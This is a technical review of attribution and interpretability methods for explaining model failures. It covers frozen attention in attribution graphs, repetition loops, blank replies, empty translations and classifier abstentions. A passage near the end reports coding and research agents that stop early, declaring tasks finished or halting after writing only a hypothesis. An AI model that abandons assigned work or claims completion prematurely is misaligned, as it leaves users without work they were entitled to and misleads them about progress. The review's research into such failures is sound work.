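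*DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts circuit tracing to image-generating models, decomposes the total input to a chosen feature. An inactive feature also has a total input, so the same calculation could recover the +5 and −8 that add up to the −3, although someone would still have to choose the feature.

### Where the model attended, and why

Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows edges from features on the first "Sally" to the logit of the second. As with RelP, holding the attention weights constant hides why the model attended to that word. In particular, the graph doesn't show that the earlier "Sally" also followed "Aunt".

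The graph for a multiple-choice question was similarly uninformative. The model had to pick the year the Second World War ended, and the correct option was "(B) 1945". According to the graph, the model answered "B" because of the "B" in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues write that freezing attention makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses an open-source version of the method, also freezes attention and notes that the effects it measures do not include any influence on attention patterns.

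In July 2025, Anthropic published a partial solution. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write each attention score, which compares a query with a key, as a product of the hidden vectors at their two positions:

score = h(query)ᵀ W h(key)

W is a matrix that belongs to the attention head. If each hidden vector is written as a sum of features, multiplying out the product gives one term for every pair of features:

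a(i) · a(j) · v(i)ᵀ W v(j)

Here v(i) and v(j) are the directions of the two features in the hidden vector. Terms for biases and reconstruction errors make up the rest of the score. With 200 active features at each position, each head has 40,000 pairs, so the researchers list them by size and inspect the largest.

For "Aunt Sally", the important heads searched both for names in general and for the name of an aunt or uncle specifically. Other heads had already copied the information that the previous word was "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features at the "Sally" position from the attention score calculation only, the model predicted generic names for aunts.

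The researchers had to change roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to get this result. They suspect that other heads compensated by attending to "Sally" when the changed heads stopped. When the researchers froze the attention of the unchanged heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes.

Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, which can conceal why a model gives a particular answer. For example, a model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the decisive features received input from various generic noun features and features for "banana", and the differences between these inputs did not explain the opposite answers. The information lay in which attention heads attended to "banana", since one set did so when the colour fitted and another when it did not. Changing the colour features that these heads used was enough to switch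 the answer from "Yes" to "No".

Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoder with sparse autoencoders at every layer to record which heads carry each edge. Each edge then spans only one layer, which avoids tracing head sequences whose number grows exponentially with the distance between layers. But edges through the MLPs are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the specific prompt.

The method also explains attention scores better than it explains the attention weights that softmax derives from them. A developer investigating a failure often wants to know why the model did not attend to the right sentence. The list includes negative terms for that sentence, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

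*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further so that it uses fewer connections. Across ten attribution graphs, the retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution. Such graphs are easier to read, but they describe the retrained model. If the original model failed on a prompt, the retrained one may fail for another reason or not at all.

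### What the features cannot reconstruct

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. It can show that something influenced the output, but a researcher can't interpret it or trace it further back. For the largest transcoder of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reconstruction error averaged 21.7% on a normalised scale.

Error nodes can dominate the graph when the text is unusual. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for password-stealing software, written with misspellings and erratic capital letters, and the model refused. Features related to refusal were active just before the reply, but almost all the nodes on the distorted words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. They consider this unsurprising because the transcoder's training data contained little text of this kind.

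Degenerate outputs may cause the same difficulty, since a page of one repeated phrase or of incoherent fragments is also unusual text. The published evaluations provide little evidence on this. In the smaller of the two models that Ameisen and colleagues studied, replacing the MLPs with features left the most likely next token unchanged on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts for which the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence, so this figure doesn't show how well the features reproduce the model when it is wrong.

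Better methods for attention do not remove the problem. Kamath and colleagues found that a feature for correct answers drew attention to "1945" in the multiple-choice question. They could not fully explain how the model identified the answer as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs that came from other words.

### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the share is hard to quantify and describe their published examples as a biased sample of success cases. Even in those cases, they believe they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

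The researchers chose the prompts, judged what counted as satisfying, and did not give separate figures for right and wrong answers, so the estimate is not a success rate for explaining failures. The share could be lower for failed outputs, where inactive features and unusual text may matter more, but no published figure shows whether it is.

Failing to find a feature in a graph is also hard to interpret. When the model wrote rhyming couplets, the researchers found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or it may have planned in a way that the transcoder had no features for. Similarly, if a graph of a failed run shows no sign of a suspected cause, the cause may be absent, or the transcoder may have no features for it.

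### Graphs of right and wrong answers

Researchers can also compare the overall shape of many graphs without interpreting individual features. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* for systems that look up documents and add them to the prompt. Such systems often give wrong answers even when the documents contain the right one. The researchers had Llama 3 8B answer questions that require combining facts from several passages, taken from the datasets HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, and used another language model to judge the answers. For each dataset, they built 500 graphs of correct answers and 500 of incorrect ones, combining the features at each token into a single node.

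The graphs of correct answers had longer paths, more connections per token and fewer isolated groups of tokens than the graphs of wrong answers. Influence was also spread more evenly across the nodes when the answer was correct, whereas graphs of wrong answers tended to depend on a few nodes. Correct answers drew more on the middle layers, about 8 to 18, and wrong answers drew more on the early ones. Guo and colleagues report the same pattern for Qwen3 8B.

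The paper plots these differences without giving their numerical values, so their size is hard to judge. It also doesn't describe any adjustment for prompt or answer length, which could affect both the longest path and the density of connections. The branching measure is ambiguous too, because the paper defines branching as two nodes feeding into a third but interprets a high value as one node feeding several others.

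Guo and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognise wrong answers from the graphs, using half of the graphs for training and validation and the other half for testing. On average, its accuracy was 11.53% higher than a simple baseline in which Llama judged whether its own answer was correct. They do not specify whether this means percentage points. The graphs evidently contain some information about correctness, but the classifier may be detecting effects of a failure rather than its causes.

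*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) applies a similar idea to single steps of a model's reasoning. The method searches the graphs for structural patterns associated with errors but, according to the paper, does not observe the underlying circuits directly.

Guo and colleagues looked for a cause using 667 MuSiQue questions with a mixture of helpful and distracting passages. More of the attribution ran between the words of the question when the model was right, especially in the early layers, while more ran from the question to parts of the answer that matched the retrieved text when it was wrong. They concluded that the model's errors came from fixing on passages that superficially resembled the question before processing the question properly.

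They tested this by changing the attention weights while the model ran. In the early layers, they multiplied attention among the question's words by 1.5 and attention to the retrieved text by 0.5. In the later layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the generated text by 1.5. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. In one case, when asked which character a singer played in the film *Country Strong*, the model first gave the singer's name, Tim McGraw. After the change, it gave the character's name, James Canter.

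This is better evidence than the comparison of shapes because the researchers changed the model and saw an effect. However, they appear to have used the same 667 questions to find the pattern and to test the remedy, and they did not compare the remedy with other changes of similar size. The remedy also acts on attention. The graphs helped the researchers guess where attention had gone wrong, but they could not show why because they hold attention fixed.

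## Repetition loops and answers that never finish

A model in a repetition loop copies its own earlier text. Attribution methods are good at tracing copied words to their source, but they can still leave the loop unexplained. In an example from *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the small open model Gemma 4 E2B was asked to list all 88 constellations in alphabetical order. Its first 47 entries were mostly correct and ended with "Virgo". Entries 48 through 88 were all "Volans".

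Each of these entries is a definite output with a logit. Attribution at entry 80 would probably give most of the credit to the 32 copies of "Volans" before it, much as "Aunt Sally" leads back to the first "Sally". This would be correct but would not explain how the loop began. In the real list, Virgo is number 86, Volans 87 and Vulpecula 88. The model had evidently skipped about 40 names, so it neared the end of the alphabet with 40 numbers still to fill. Skipping those names may well have caused the loop, but attribution cannot give credit to names that the model never wrote. Concluding that the prompt's request for 88 names played no part would be the self-attribution fallacy.

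### Entry, persistence and stopping

A researcher has to ask separately why a loop began, why it continued and why the answer did not end, because each question has its own attribution target.

| Question | Where to look | Usable target |
|---|---|---|
| Entry: why did the loop begin? | The start of the second copy | The logit of the repeated token minus that of a token that would have moved the answer on |
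| Persistence: why did it continue? | One full cycle of the loop | The logarithm of the chance of leaving the loop during that cycle |
| Stopping: why did the answer not end? | Points where the answer could have ended | The stop token's logit minus that of the token the model chose |

In the constellation list, the entry target would compare "Volans" with "Vulpecula" at entry 49. The persistence target would measure the chance that a later entry contains anything other than "Volans". To study stopping, a researcher would compare the stop token with the line break that starts the next entry. Leaving the loop would not have ended the answer, because the model could have written another name and continued to entry 88.

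The entry target requires the loop to have a clear beginning. If the loop develops gradually, a researcher can instead explain the share of sampled answers that loop, as measured by a loop detector. Lazaridis and colleagues built a detector that looks for an exact sequence of 5 to 40 tokens repeated at least three times at the end of the output, or for four consecutive lines with the same content. In a test on 81 outputs, human reviewers confirmed 88% of the loops the detector flagged, and the detector found 82% of the loops they had identified.

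### Why loops rarely end by themselves

Once a loop has begun, the text that would continue it is known in advance. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, use this to calculate how long a loop will last. If a cycle has L tokens, and q(1) to q(L) are the probabilities of the tokens that continue the loop, the chance of completing one more copy is

Q = q(1) × q(2) × … × q(L)

The chance of completing several more copies is the product of their Q values. Suppose a cycle has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 99.9%. Then Q is about 98%, which leaves a 2% chance of escape per cycle. After 50 cycles, 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, of runs are still looping. If each token had a probability of 99.995%, the chance of escape would be 0.1% per cycle, and about 95% of runs would still be looping after 50 cycles. The average number of further copies would rise from 49 to 999, although every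 token is nearly certain in both cases.

Real loops also reinforce themselves, because each copy makes the next one more likely. Suppose a run has a 20% chance of escaping the loop in the first cycle. If that chance stayed the same, only about one run in 70,000 would still be looping after 50 cycles. If it halved after each cycle, about 65% of runs would never escape, even with no length limit and some chance of escape in every cycle.

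Chen and Wang measured this effect by feeding eleven open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, sentences repeated up to 200 times. They recorded the probability q of continuing the loop at each position, without using gradients or changing the model. The typical token's log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), rose steeply over the first few repetitions and reached between 6 and 18 after 200, depending on the model. The chance that the next token breaks the loop is 0.25% at log-odds of 6 and about one in 66 million at 18.

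An obvious target for persistence is log Q, the log-probability of the cycle, but softmax saturation makes its gradient tiny. The logarithm of the escape chance, log(1 − Q), has a much larger gradient:

∇log(1 − Q) = −Q/(1 − Q) · ∇log Q

At a Q of 99.9%, the factor is −999. For a single cycle, the two targets rank the inputs identically apart from the sign, but they differ when a researcher sums them over many cycles. A sum of log Q depends mostly on the early cycles, when escape was still fairly likely. With log(1 − Q), halving the chance of escape counts equally in every cycle, which makes sense because halving it roughly doubles the expected length of the loop.

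The decoding rule can make it impossible to escape a loop. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 90%. If the token that continues the loop has a probability of 90% or more, it is the only candidate, and Chen and Wang call the position locked. If the repeated passage is five tokens long and each token has a probability of 92%, sampling from the full distribution would complete the next copy 66% of the time, while top-p sampling would complete it every time. Attribution could explain why the model gave these tokens such high probabilities, but not why the decoding program discarded the alternatives.

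With top-p at 90%, 71% to 100% of the test sequences, depending on the model, were locked at every position for the last ten measured repetitions. None were locked without top-p or a similar cutoff. A loop can also run to the limit without a lock. Chen and Wang had Qwen3-4B generate 360 structured answers, such as tables and JSON records, at a temperature of 0.6, which makes the most likely tokens even more likely. Of these answers, 59 looped to the limit with the default cutoffs and 53 without any cutoff. Raising the temperature to 1, also without a cutoff, reduced the number to 24. For Llama 3.1 8B, the three figures were 54, 40 and 0. The decoding settings, mainly the low temperature, therefore contributed to many of these loops.

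### Heads and neurons that copy

Induction heads are attention heads that continue a pattern by attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. After "a b c d e c", for example, an induction head attends to the "d" and makes another "d" more likely. Models need this ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt.

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, looked for induction heads in Llama 3.1 8B by feeding it repeated sequences of random tokens. They then ablated the strongest heads by setting their attention weights to zero, and tested whether the model could tell patterned strings such as "XHXH" from random ones after seeing ten examples. Ablating three or more of the model's 1,024 heads reduced the share of patterned strings it recognised by 75 to 77 percentage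 points. Some of the ablated models also produced broken text. This is strong evidence that the heads matter for recognising patterns, but the task did not involve loops, so it does not show that the heads cause any particular loop.

Single neurons also respond to repetition. For *Repetition Neurons* (2024), Hiraoka and Inui collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. They compared each neuron's average activation in the 30 tokens before the second copy of the repeated text began with its average in the 30 tokens after, and selected the neurons whose activation rose most. They then tested these neurons by ablation, setting them to zero from the start of the second copy in 100 new looping texts per model. This reduced the number of texts with repetition by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, a larger reduction than from zeroing random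 neurons.

Hiraoka and Inui also tried the reverse, raising the activation of these neurons in texts that did not loop. This produced more loops than activating random neurons, although random neurons caused many too. In one example, the model finished its sentence and then began copying text from before the intervention. Artificially activating these neurons can therefore start a loop, but it is less clear whether they start loops under ordinary conditions, since the selection method would also pick out neurons that merely respond to repetition.

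Hiraoka and Inui infer from the ablation result that these neurons account for roughly 30% of the repetition problem. Such a share is hard to justify, because if two groups of neurons can each sustain a loop alone, the loop continues when only one is removed, and each group would seem to account for 0% of it. If the loop instead needs both groups, removing either one stops it, and each would seem to account for 100%.

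Ablation can still be useful for reducing repetition. Doan and colleagues found that zeroing repetition neurons in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B reduced repetition with little harm, while zeroing those in the late layers lowered the recognition of patterned strings by up to 60 percentage points. They also describe earlier work by Weichuan Wang and colleagues (2024) that used Integrated Gradients to find a small set of repetition neurons. Gradients can help find such neurons, but ablation was again needed to test their effect.

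### Identical loops with different mechanisms

The same repeated text can come from different processes inside a model. For *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), Mahaut and Franzon gave Pythia 1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 sentences and had it continue each one with greedy decoding. The model began repeating itself in 82% of cases. For each of these natural loops, they wrote a second prompt that contained the repeated passage twice, which led the model to copy it and produce the same repeated text as the original prompt.

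Mahaut and Franzon compared each attention head's support for the token that would continue the loop with its support for the most likely token that would end it. One head in layer 4 and one in layer 9 supported both natural and copied loops. A head in layer 8 supported natural loops but opposed copied ones, while one in layer 10 was strongly active only in copied loops. Natural loops had high token probabilities from the first cycle and drew support from many heads. Copied loops began with low token probabilities and relied on a few heads, while several others increasingly opposed the repetition.

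In natural loops, the two shared heads became most active only in the second cycle, when the text already contained enough repetition to copy. The mechanism that starts a loop may therefore differ from the one that sustains it, and attribution at a late token could find the copying heads but miss whatever started the loop. The evidence is observational, since Mahaut and Franzon did not remove any heads. The difference between the two kinds of loop was also smaller in Pythia 70M.

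### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer, can loop in a way that other models rarely do. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduced LoopBench, a set of 700 problems in high-precision arithmetic and recursive logic. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of them, and Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking enabled on 4.7%. Every type of model sometimes got stuck repeating digits, but mainly reasoning models got stuck repeating sentences. Sentence loops occurred in 45% of the 7B model's answers and in less than 3% of the answers from each model without reasoning training.

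In the 14-billion-parameter version of the same model, loops of repeated sentences developed in stages. The model first returned to the same ideas in different words, and its hidden vectors began to move through a recurring set of states. Words such as "But" and "Wait" became more frequent and received more attention. Then the model began repeating itself word for word, entropy fell towards zero, and attention concentrated on the start of the text and the most recent tokens, which were by then mostly repeats. Duan and colleagues conclude that attention drives the loop, but they base this on observed attention weights and hidden vectors. Showing that attention causes the loops would require changing it and checking whether loops become rarer.

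They trained a linear classifier to recognise an approaching loop from the hidden vectors, and combined its scores over several sentences into a warning. Across eight models, this method detected 64% to 76% of loops, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the repetition began, but it also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal runs. The classifier's score has a gradient, so a researcher could use it as a target for attributing entry into a loop to earlier text, before any sentence has repeated. Given the false alarms, the attribution might sometimes reflect hesitant reasoning instead of an approaching loop.

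The cause may also lie in training. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that every open reasoning model it tested looped on competition mathematics problems at low temperatures. Most models looped more on harder problems. Smaller models looped more than larger ones from the same family, and models trained on another model's answers looped far more than their teachers. The researchers attribute this to imperfect learning. They trained models on an artificial graph puzzle and found that hard-to-learn steps made the models risk-averse, which led to loops at low temperatures.

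Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation between loops and either model size or this kind of training. However, their figures for the distilled Qwen models fall with size, from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion. The Qwen3 models show no such trend. If imperfect learning is the cause, attribution on a finished model can show only its consequences, because the gradient traces how the model's weights produced an output and doesn't cover the training that set them.

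### From stopping a loop to finding its cause

Lazaridis and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether gradients can find the parts of a model responsible for a loop. They prompted four Gemma 4 models for long factual lists. For each neuron in a chosen layer, they calculated gradient × activation, with the log-probability of the looping token as the target. They then changed the weights of high-ranking neurons and generated complete answers to see whether the loops disappeared.

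In Gemma 4 E2B, reversing the sign of a single neuron's output removed all 13 loops in the 128 runs that the researchers used to choose the change. In 96 new runs, the change prevented 5 loops but introduced 3, so the total fell only from 6 to 4. The number of answers that ended on their own also fell, from 90 to 81.

A reversal is also hard to interpret. Suppose the looping token leads by 1.5 and one neuron supplies 1 of that lead. Zeroing the neuron leaves a lead of 0.5, so the loop continues. Reversing it makes the lead −0.5, so the loop ends, but partly because the neuron now pushes against it. In the experiment, zeroing the three neurons that most favoured the loop left 4 of the 13 loops in place.

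Lazaridis and colleagues compared the final version of each change with five random changes of the same kind and size. The 26B model is a mixture of experts, so they switched off experts there instead of neurons, choosing them by how much more often the router used them during a loop.

| Gemma 4 model | Parts changed | Loops in 96 new runs | After the chosen change | After a random change (average) |
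|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 | 1 | 4.6 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 | 2 | 14.6 |
| 26B | 3 experts | 9 | 6 | 5.6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 | 8.6 |

The chosen changes cut the total from 46 loops to 12, but random changes also reduced it, to about 33. In the 26B model, random changes removed slightly more loops than the chosen one. Almost any change to the model can alter a sampled answer, so the end of a loop is weak evidence on its own. The evidence is strongest for E4B, where changing the chosen neurons removed more loops than changing any random set, both with and without thinking.

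The attribution rankings were unstable. Between different looping runs on the same prompt, the rank correlation averaged 0.056 for E4B and 0.122 for 31B. Saturation may partly explain this, since the looping token is nearly certain at most positions and the few uncertain positions could dominate the score. Lazaridis and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they use attribution only to suggest candidates.

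Different prompts also seem to involve different neurons. The 31B model tended to get stuck on "The Message" when listing episodes of *Firefly*, and on "The Detail" for *The Wire*. Removing neurons that ranked highly for both prompts left 9 to 11 loops in 64 runs, compared with 13 before. Removing the top neurons for each prompt left none. In E2B, changes in layers 10 and 12 worked better than changes in layers 13 to 15, which contributed most to the looping token. This is perhaps because the changes in layers 10 and 12 redirected the answer before the loop took hold.

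More generally, a change that stops the loop does not necessarily identify the part that caused it. Suppose component A adds 5 to the logit of a repeated word in all text, component B adds 3 only in the failed run, and other influences subtract 6. The word then leads by 2 and the loop continues. Removing A changes the lead to −3, and removing B changes it to −1, so either removal stops the loop. But A is just as active in a normal run, where the word trails by 1. Only B differs between the two runs, and the ablations alone do not show this.

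A change outside the model can also end a loop. Chen and Wang designed a penalty that lowers a token's logit more each time the same continuation recurs. When they added it to DRY, an existing repetition penalty, the number of loops that reached the length limit fell from 150 to 0 in 1,800 structured answers. This result does not show which part of the model produced the loops.

Steering experiments have a similar limitation. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025), Yao, Yang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose layers by how strongly each favoured a repeated word, such as another "Jack" after a string of them, over an alternative such as "Jackson". They then boosted the features in those layers one at a time and selected those that made the output repetitive.

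For Llama 3.1 8B on prompts that ask for lists, boosting all the selected features in one layer raised a repetition score from 0.28 to 0.62. Boosting the same number of other features raised it only to 0.29. This comparison is partly circular, because Yao and colleagues selected the first group for raising the score and drew the second from features that had not raised it enough to be selected. Switching off the selected features lowered the score to 0.19, which is better evidence that they contribute to ordinary repetition. The score counts any repeated word, so it also picks up repetition outside loops.

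The evidence that a component causes a loop would be stronger if it came from several tests. Before the loop begins, the component should behave differently than it does in a similar successful run, and changing it at that point should prevent the loop more often than random changes do. The change should also leave useful copying intact, because otherwise it may have stopped the loop by damaging a general ability. Hiraoka and Inui tested interventions in both directions and compared them with interventions on random neurons, but they ablated neurons only after the second copy had begun.

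### Runs that wander without repeating

Some runs reach the length limit without repeating any passage exactly. Lazaridis and colleagues call one form of this "doom looping". With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the 26B and 31B models often tried to recall a fact, rejected their own attempt and started again in different words. One run used thousands of tokens on a single episode title and included the words "I am looping". The changes that had reduced exact repetition mostly replaced it with this kind of self-correction. The researchers suspect that the models lacked the facts, but they did not establish the cause.

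A test of Qwen3.5-4B on 400 prompts suggests that answers often fail to end without triggering a repetition detector. Only 95 answers ended by themselves, and the detector, which looks for exact repetition, flagged 181, so at least 124 neither ended nor were flagged. Changing 100 neurons removed the repetition from 111 of the flagged answers, but 54 of those still reached the length limit. A training method that penalises loops removed all detected repetition, but 211 answers still failed to end.

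Some of these runs may have just needed more tokens to finish. With thinking on, 40 of 48 new runs of the 26B Gemma model failed to finish within 1,536 tokens, although the detector flagged only five as loops. Raising the token limit would show which runs were still making progress. The unbounded runs that Tan and colleagues excluded could also include loops and wandering answers.

Much less is known about the internal causes of wandering than about those of exact loops. None of these studies traced a wandering run to specific neurons or heads and confirmed the result. Lazaridis and colleagues came closest when they switched off experts associated with self-correction in the 26B model. This removed some late exact loops but caused failures on prompts the model had handled well, which suggests that these experts also help with ordinary checking.

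The stopping target still applies to these runs. At a point where the model has reached an acceptable answer, a researcher can compare the token that would end the reasoning with the "Wait" or "But" that continued it. Choosing that point takes judgment, and preventing one "Wait" may only lead to another a sentence later. A broader target is the share of sampled continuations that finish within, say, 500 tokens, which is useful only if at least some of them do.

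## Empty answers, abstentions and missed detections

Some failures leave almost no output to examine, unlike a rambling run of thousands of tokens. A model may return a blank reply or withhold an answer, or an object detector may miss a backpack in a photograph. To find out why an output is missing, a researcher has to decide what it should have been.

### Stopping before the first word

A reply is blank when the decoding rule picks the stop token at the first position. The stop token's logit can serve as the attribution target, but it says more when a researcher compares it with another score. Dräger (2026), in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, uses the margin between the stop token and its closest rival:

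m = z(stop) − max z(w)

The maximum is over every token w except the stop token. Under greedy decoding, the answer ends as soon as m rises above zero.

When a model gives a blank reply, the most likely alternative to the stop token may have little to do with the missing answer. If the question was "What is the capital of France?", the alternative could be "Sure", "The" or "Paris". Comparing the stop token with "Sure" would probably highlight the parts of the prompt that affect how a reply opens, while comparing it with "Paris" would be more likely to highlight "capital" and "France".

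A researcher can avoid choosing a word by comparing the stop token with all the others together. If p is the stop token's probability, the target is

log(p / (1 − p)) = z(stop) − log Σ exp(z(w))

where the sum leaves out the stop token. At a single position, this target ranks the inputs in the same order as the stop token's log-probability, but its gradient does not shrink when the model is nearly certain.

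Whether the model appears to prefer stopping can depend on what the stop token is compared with. Suppose the stop token has a logit of 3, three possible first words have a logit of 2 each, and all other tokens are negligible. The stop token leads each first word by 1 and has a probability of about 48%, so greedy decoding, which picks the most likely single token, returns a blank reply. Yet the model gives a probability of about 52% to starting an answer, split among the three first words.

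A blank reply is in one respect easier to trace than a loop, because the model has not yet generated any tokens and the gradient runs directly back to the prompt. However, the position where the model chooses the stop token may reveal little about why it stopped. Dräger studied this in small recurrent networks, which carry a single hidden state from one step to the next. The networks learned to copy a sequence of eight symbols two, three or four times and then stop.

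In one type of network, the hidden state held the number of tokens left to copy, even while the margin was still negative. This countdown determines when the network stops, and the margin only shows when the countdown has ended. Dräger learned a transformation that turns a state at the boundary between two copies into a state with one fewer copy left. When Dräger applied it to new sequences, the networks stopped one copy early and produced the entire shortened output correctly in 94.4% of cases.

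In the other type, a linear state space model, 64 parts of the hidden state contributed to the margin. Their contributions largely cancelled during copying and reinforced each other only near the end, so their sum at an earlier step would hide most of the mechanism. These networks had 128 hidden units and performed a single task, so it is an open question whether language models keep a similar count.

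### When the most probable translation is empty

An empty output can also be the most probable one even though the stop token is an unlikely first token. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found this in translation models of the time, in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. Their search is guaranteed to find a model's most probable translation. Adding a token can only lower a translation's probability, so the search can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than a complete one it has found.

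An exact search for a transformer's most probable German translation returned an empty one for 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences. Greedy decoding never returned an empty translation, and neither did beam search, which kept the ten most probable partial translations at each step. Beam search missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and these misses made its output usable. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, beam search scored 30.3 and the exact search scored 2.1.

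An empty translation can be the most probable one because the probability of a translation is the product of its token probabilities. If every token of a 20-token translation has a probability of 70%, the whole translation has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. An empty translation needs only a stop token, so it is more probable if that token has a probability of 0.1% at the first position. Greedy decoding would never choose it, because the first word has a probability of 70%. The most probable translation should be empty more often for longer sentences, and for sentences of over 40 tokens it almost always was.

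The gradient of the stop token's logit would explain very little here, because nothing unusual happened at the first position. A better target is the difference between two whole outputs:

log p(empty) − log p(translation)

In the example, this is −6.91 − (−7.13), or about 0.22. Twenty of the 21 terms come from the translation, so the attribution mostly shows what kept the translation's words from being more probable. The attribution also depends on which translation the researcher supplies, since a different wording would have different terms.

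Stahlberg and Byrne found the problem in other architectures too, although the empty translation scored highest for only 25.8% of sentences in their largest transformer. Forbidding translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence did not solve it, because many of the translations that then scored highest were less than half as long as the source. They concluded that the models were biased towards short outputs, not just empty ones. *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2021) describes a decoding method that avoids the problem by choosing a translation that resembles many other likely ones, which an empty sentence does not.

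### Premature stopping in recent models

Recent language models also stop too early. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, frequently returned nothing when a coding prompt ended with the marks that close a block of code. The researchers suspected that the models treated these marks as the end of a document, and removed the marks from the prompts to get answers.

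Gradient attribution suits this case well because the suspected cause is a visible part of the prompt and the model outputs the stop token at a known position. If the explanation is right, the closing marks should have a high positive score when the target is the stop token's logit minus the logit of a plausible first token of code. Deleting the marks would then test the explanation independently.

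A language model that doesn't write from left to right needs a different target. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that starts with 64 masked positions and repeatedly fills in the one where it is most confident. It sometimes filled the whole block with stop tokens, one at a time from the last position to the first. The researchers consider this plausible because blocks in the training data often end with several stop tokens in a row.

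The model fills the first position in such a block last. By then, the other 63 positions hold stop tokens, and attribution would probably assign most of the credit to them. The more useful target is the stop token the model places in position 64 at the first step, when the rest of the block is still masked.

An agent working through a task over many turns can stop early, even when the text it has written is good. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running on Qwen3.7-Max that had to complete a research project. It stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds, ending with a hypothesis and the words "Ready for your next instruction." It had not written or run any experiment code.

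After that sentence, a stop token is almost inevitable, and its attribution would mostly point back to the sentence. The agent's final message began with "Stopping", so a researcher could compare that word with one that would have started the next stage. To choose the alternative word, the researcher has to decide what the agent should have done.

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) measured how often coding agents stopped early on 104 tasks that required building a whole software project. It counted a stop as early if the agent declared the task finished in fewer than 100 turns. A Qwen3 thinking model did so on 49.0% of the tasks, GPT-5 on 13.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 on none. GPT-5 never declared the task finished on 84.5% of the tasks. It tended to halt and wait for guidance from a user, often asking a question instead of taking a further action.

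The researchers attribute the early stops to overconfidence, which is a reasonable guess, but stopping rates alone can't confirm it. A stop token's score also doesn't show that a stop was premature. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines premature termination as ending before the output meets the end conditions required by the task's instructions. The same stop token with the same logit would be correct if the user had asked only for a hypothesis.

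### Withheld answers

Some classifiers have a reject option, which withholds the answer for an input x if its certainty r(x) is below a threshold θ. One choice for r is the probability of the most likely class. With a threshold of 80%, for example, the classifier would withhold a diagnosis that it gave a probability of 65%.

An abstention of this kind comes with an obvious number to explain. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, studied classifiers that store typical examples of each class, called prototypes, and give an input the class of the nearest one. One of their certainty measures is

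r = (d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁)

Here d₁ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype, and d₂ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. If d₁ is 4 and d₂ is 6, the certainty r is 0.2, and the classifier rejects the input at a threshold of 0.3. The gradient of r shows which feature changes would raise r fastest, but not how large those changes would have to be for r to reach 0.3.

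Artelt and colleagues answer that question with a counterfactual, an altered input that the classifier would have accepted:

minimise ‖x − x′‖₁ subject to r(x′) ≥ θ

The expression ‖x − x′‖₁ adds up the sizes of the changes to all features, which favours explanations that change only a few. A doctor might learn, for example, that the classifier would have given a diagnosis if two blood values had been closer to normal.

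To test whether such explanations find the real cause of a rejection, the researchers added noise to 30% of the features in four datasets, three of them medical. They kept the inputs that the classifier rejected only because of the noise, and checked how many of the noisy features each counterfactual changed. With the measure above, the counterfactuals changed 96% to 100% of the noisy features. When r was the distance to the boundary between two classes, they changed only 45% to 72%.

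The search may have succeeded despite the low figures, because the smallest change that would prevent an abstention need not involve all of its causes. The breast cancer data has 30 features, so the noise affected nine. With the boundary measure, counterfactuals for this dataset changed about four features on average, and four changes can recover at most 44% of nine features. A small change was enough to get the input accepted, so the search left the other noisy features unchanged. A simpler method, which used the nearest accepted training example as the counterfactual, recovered 100% in every test, but it changed every feature on three of the four datasets.

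*Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) extends the approach to any classifier by approximating the reject option near the input with a simpler model. Its counterfactuals were again simple but identified fewer of the relevant features than the approximation did.

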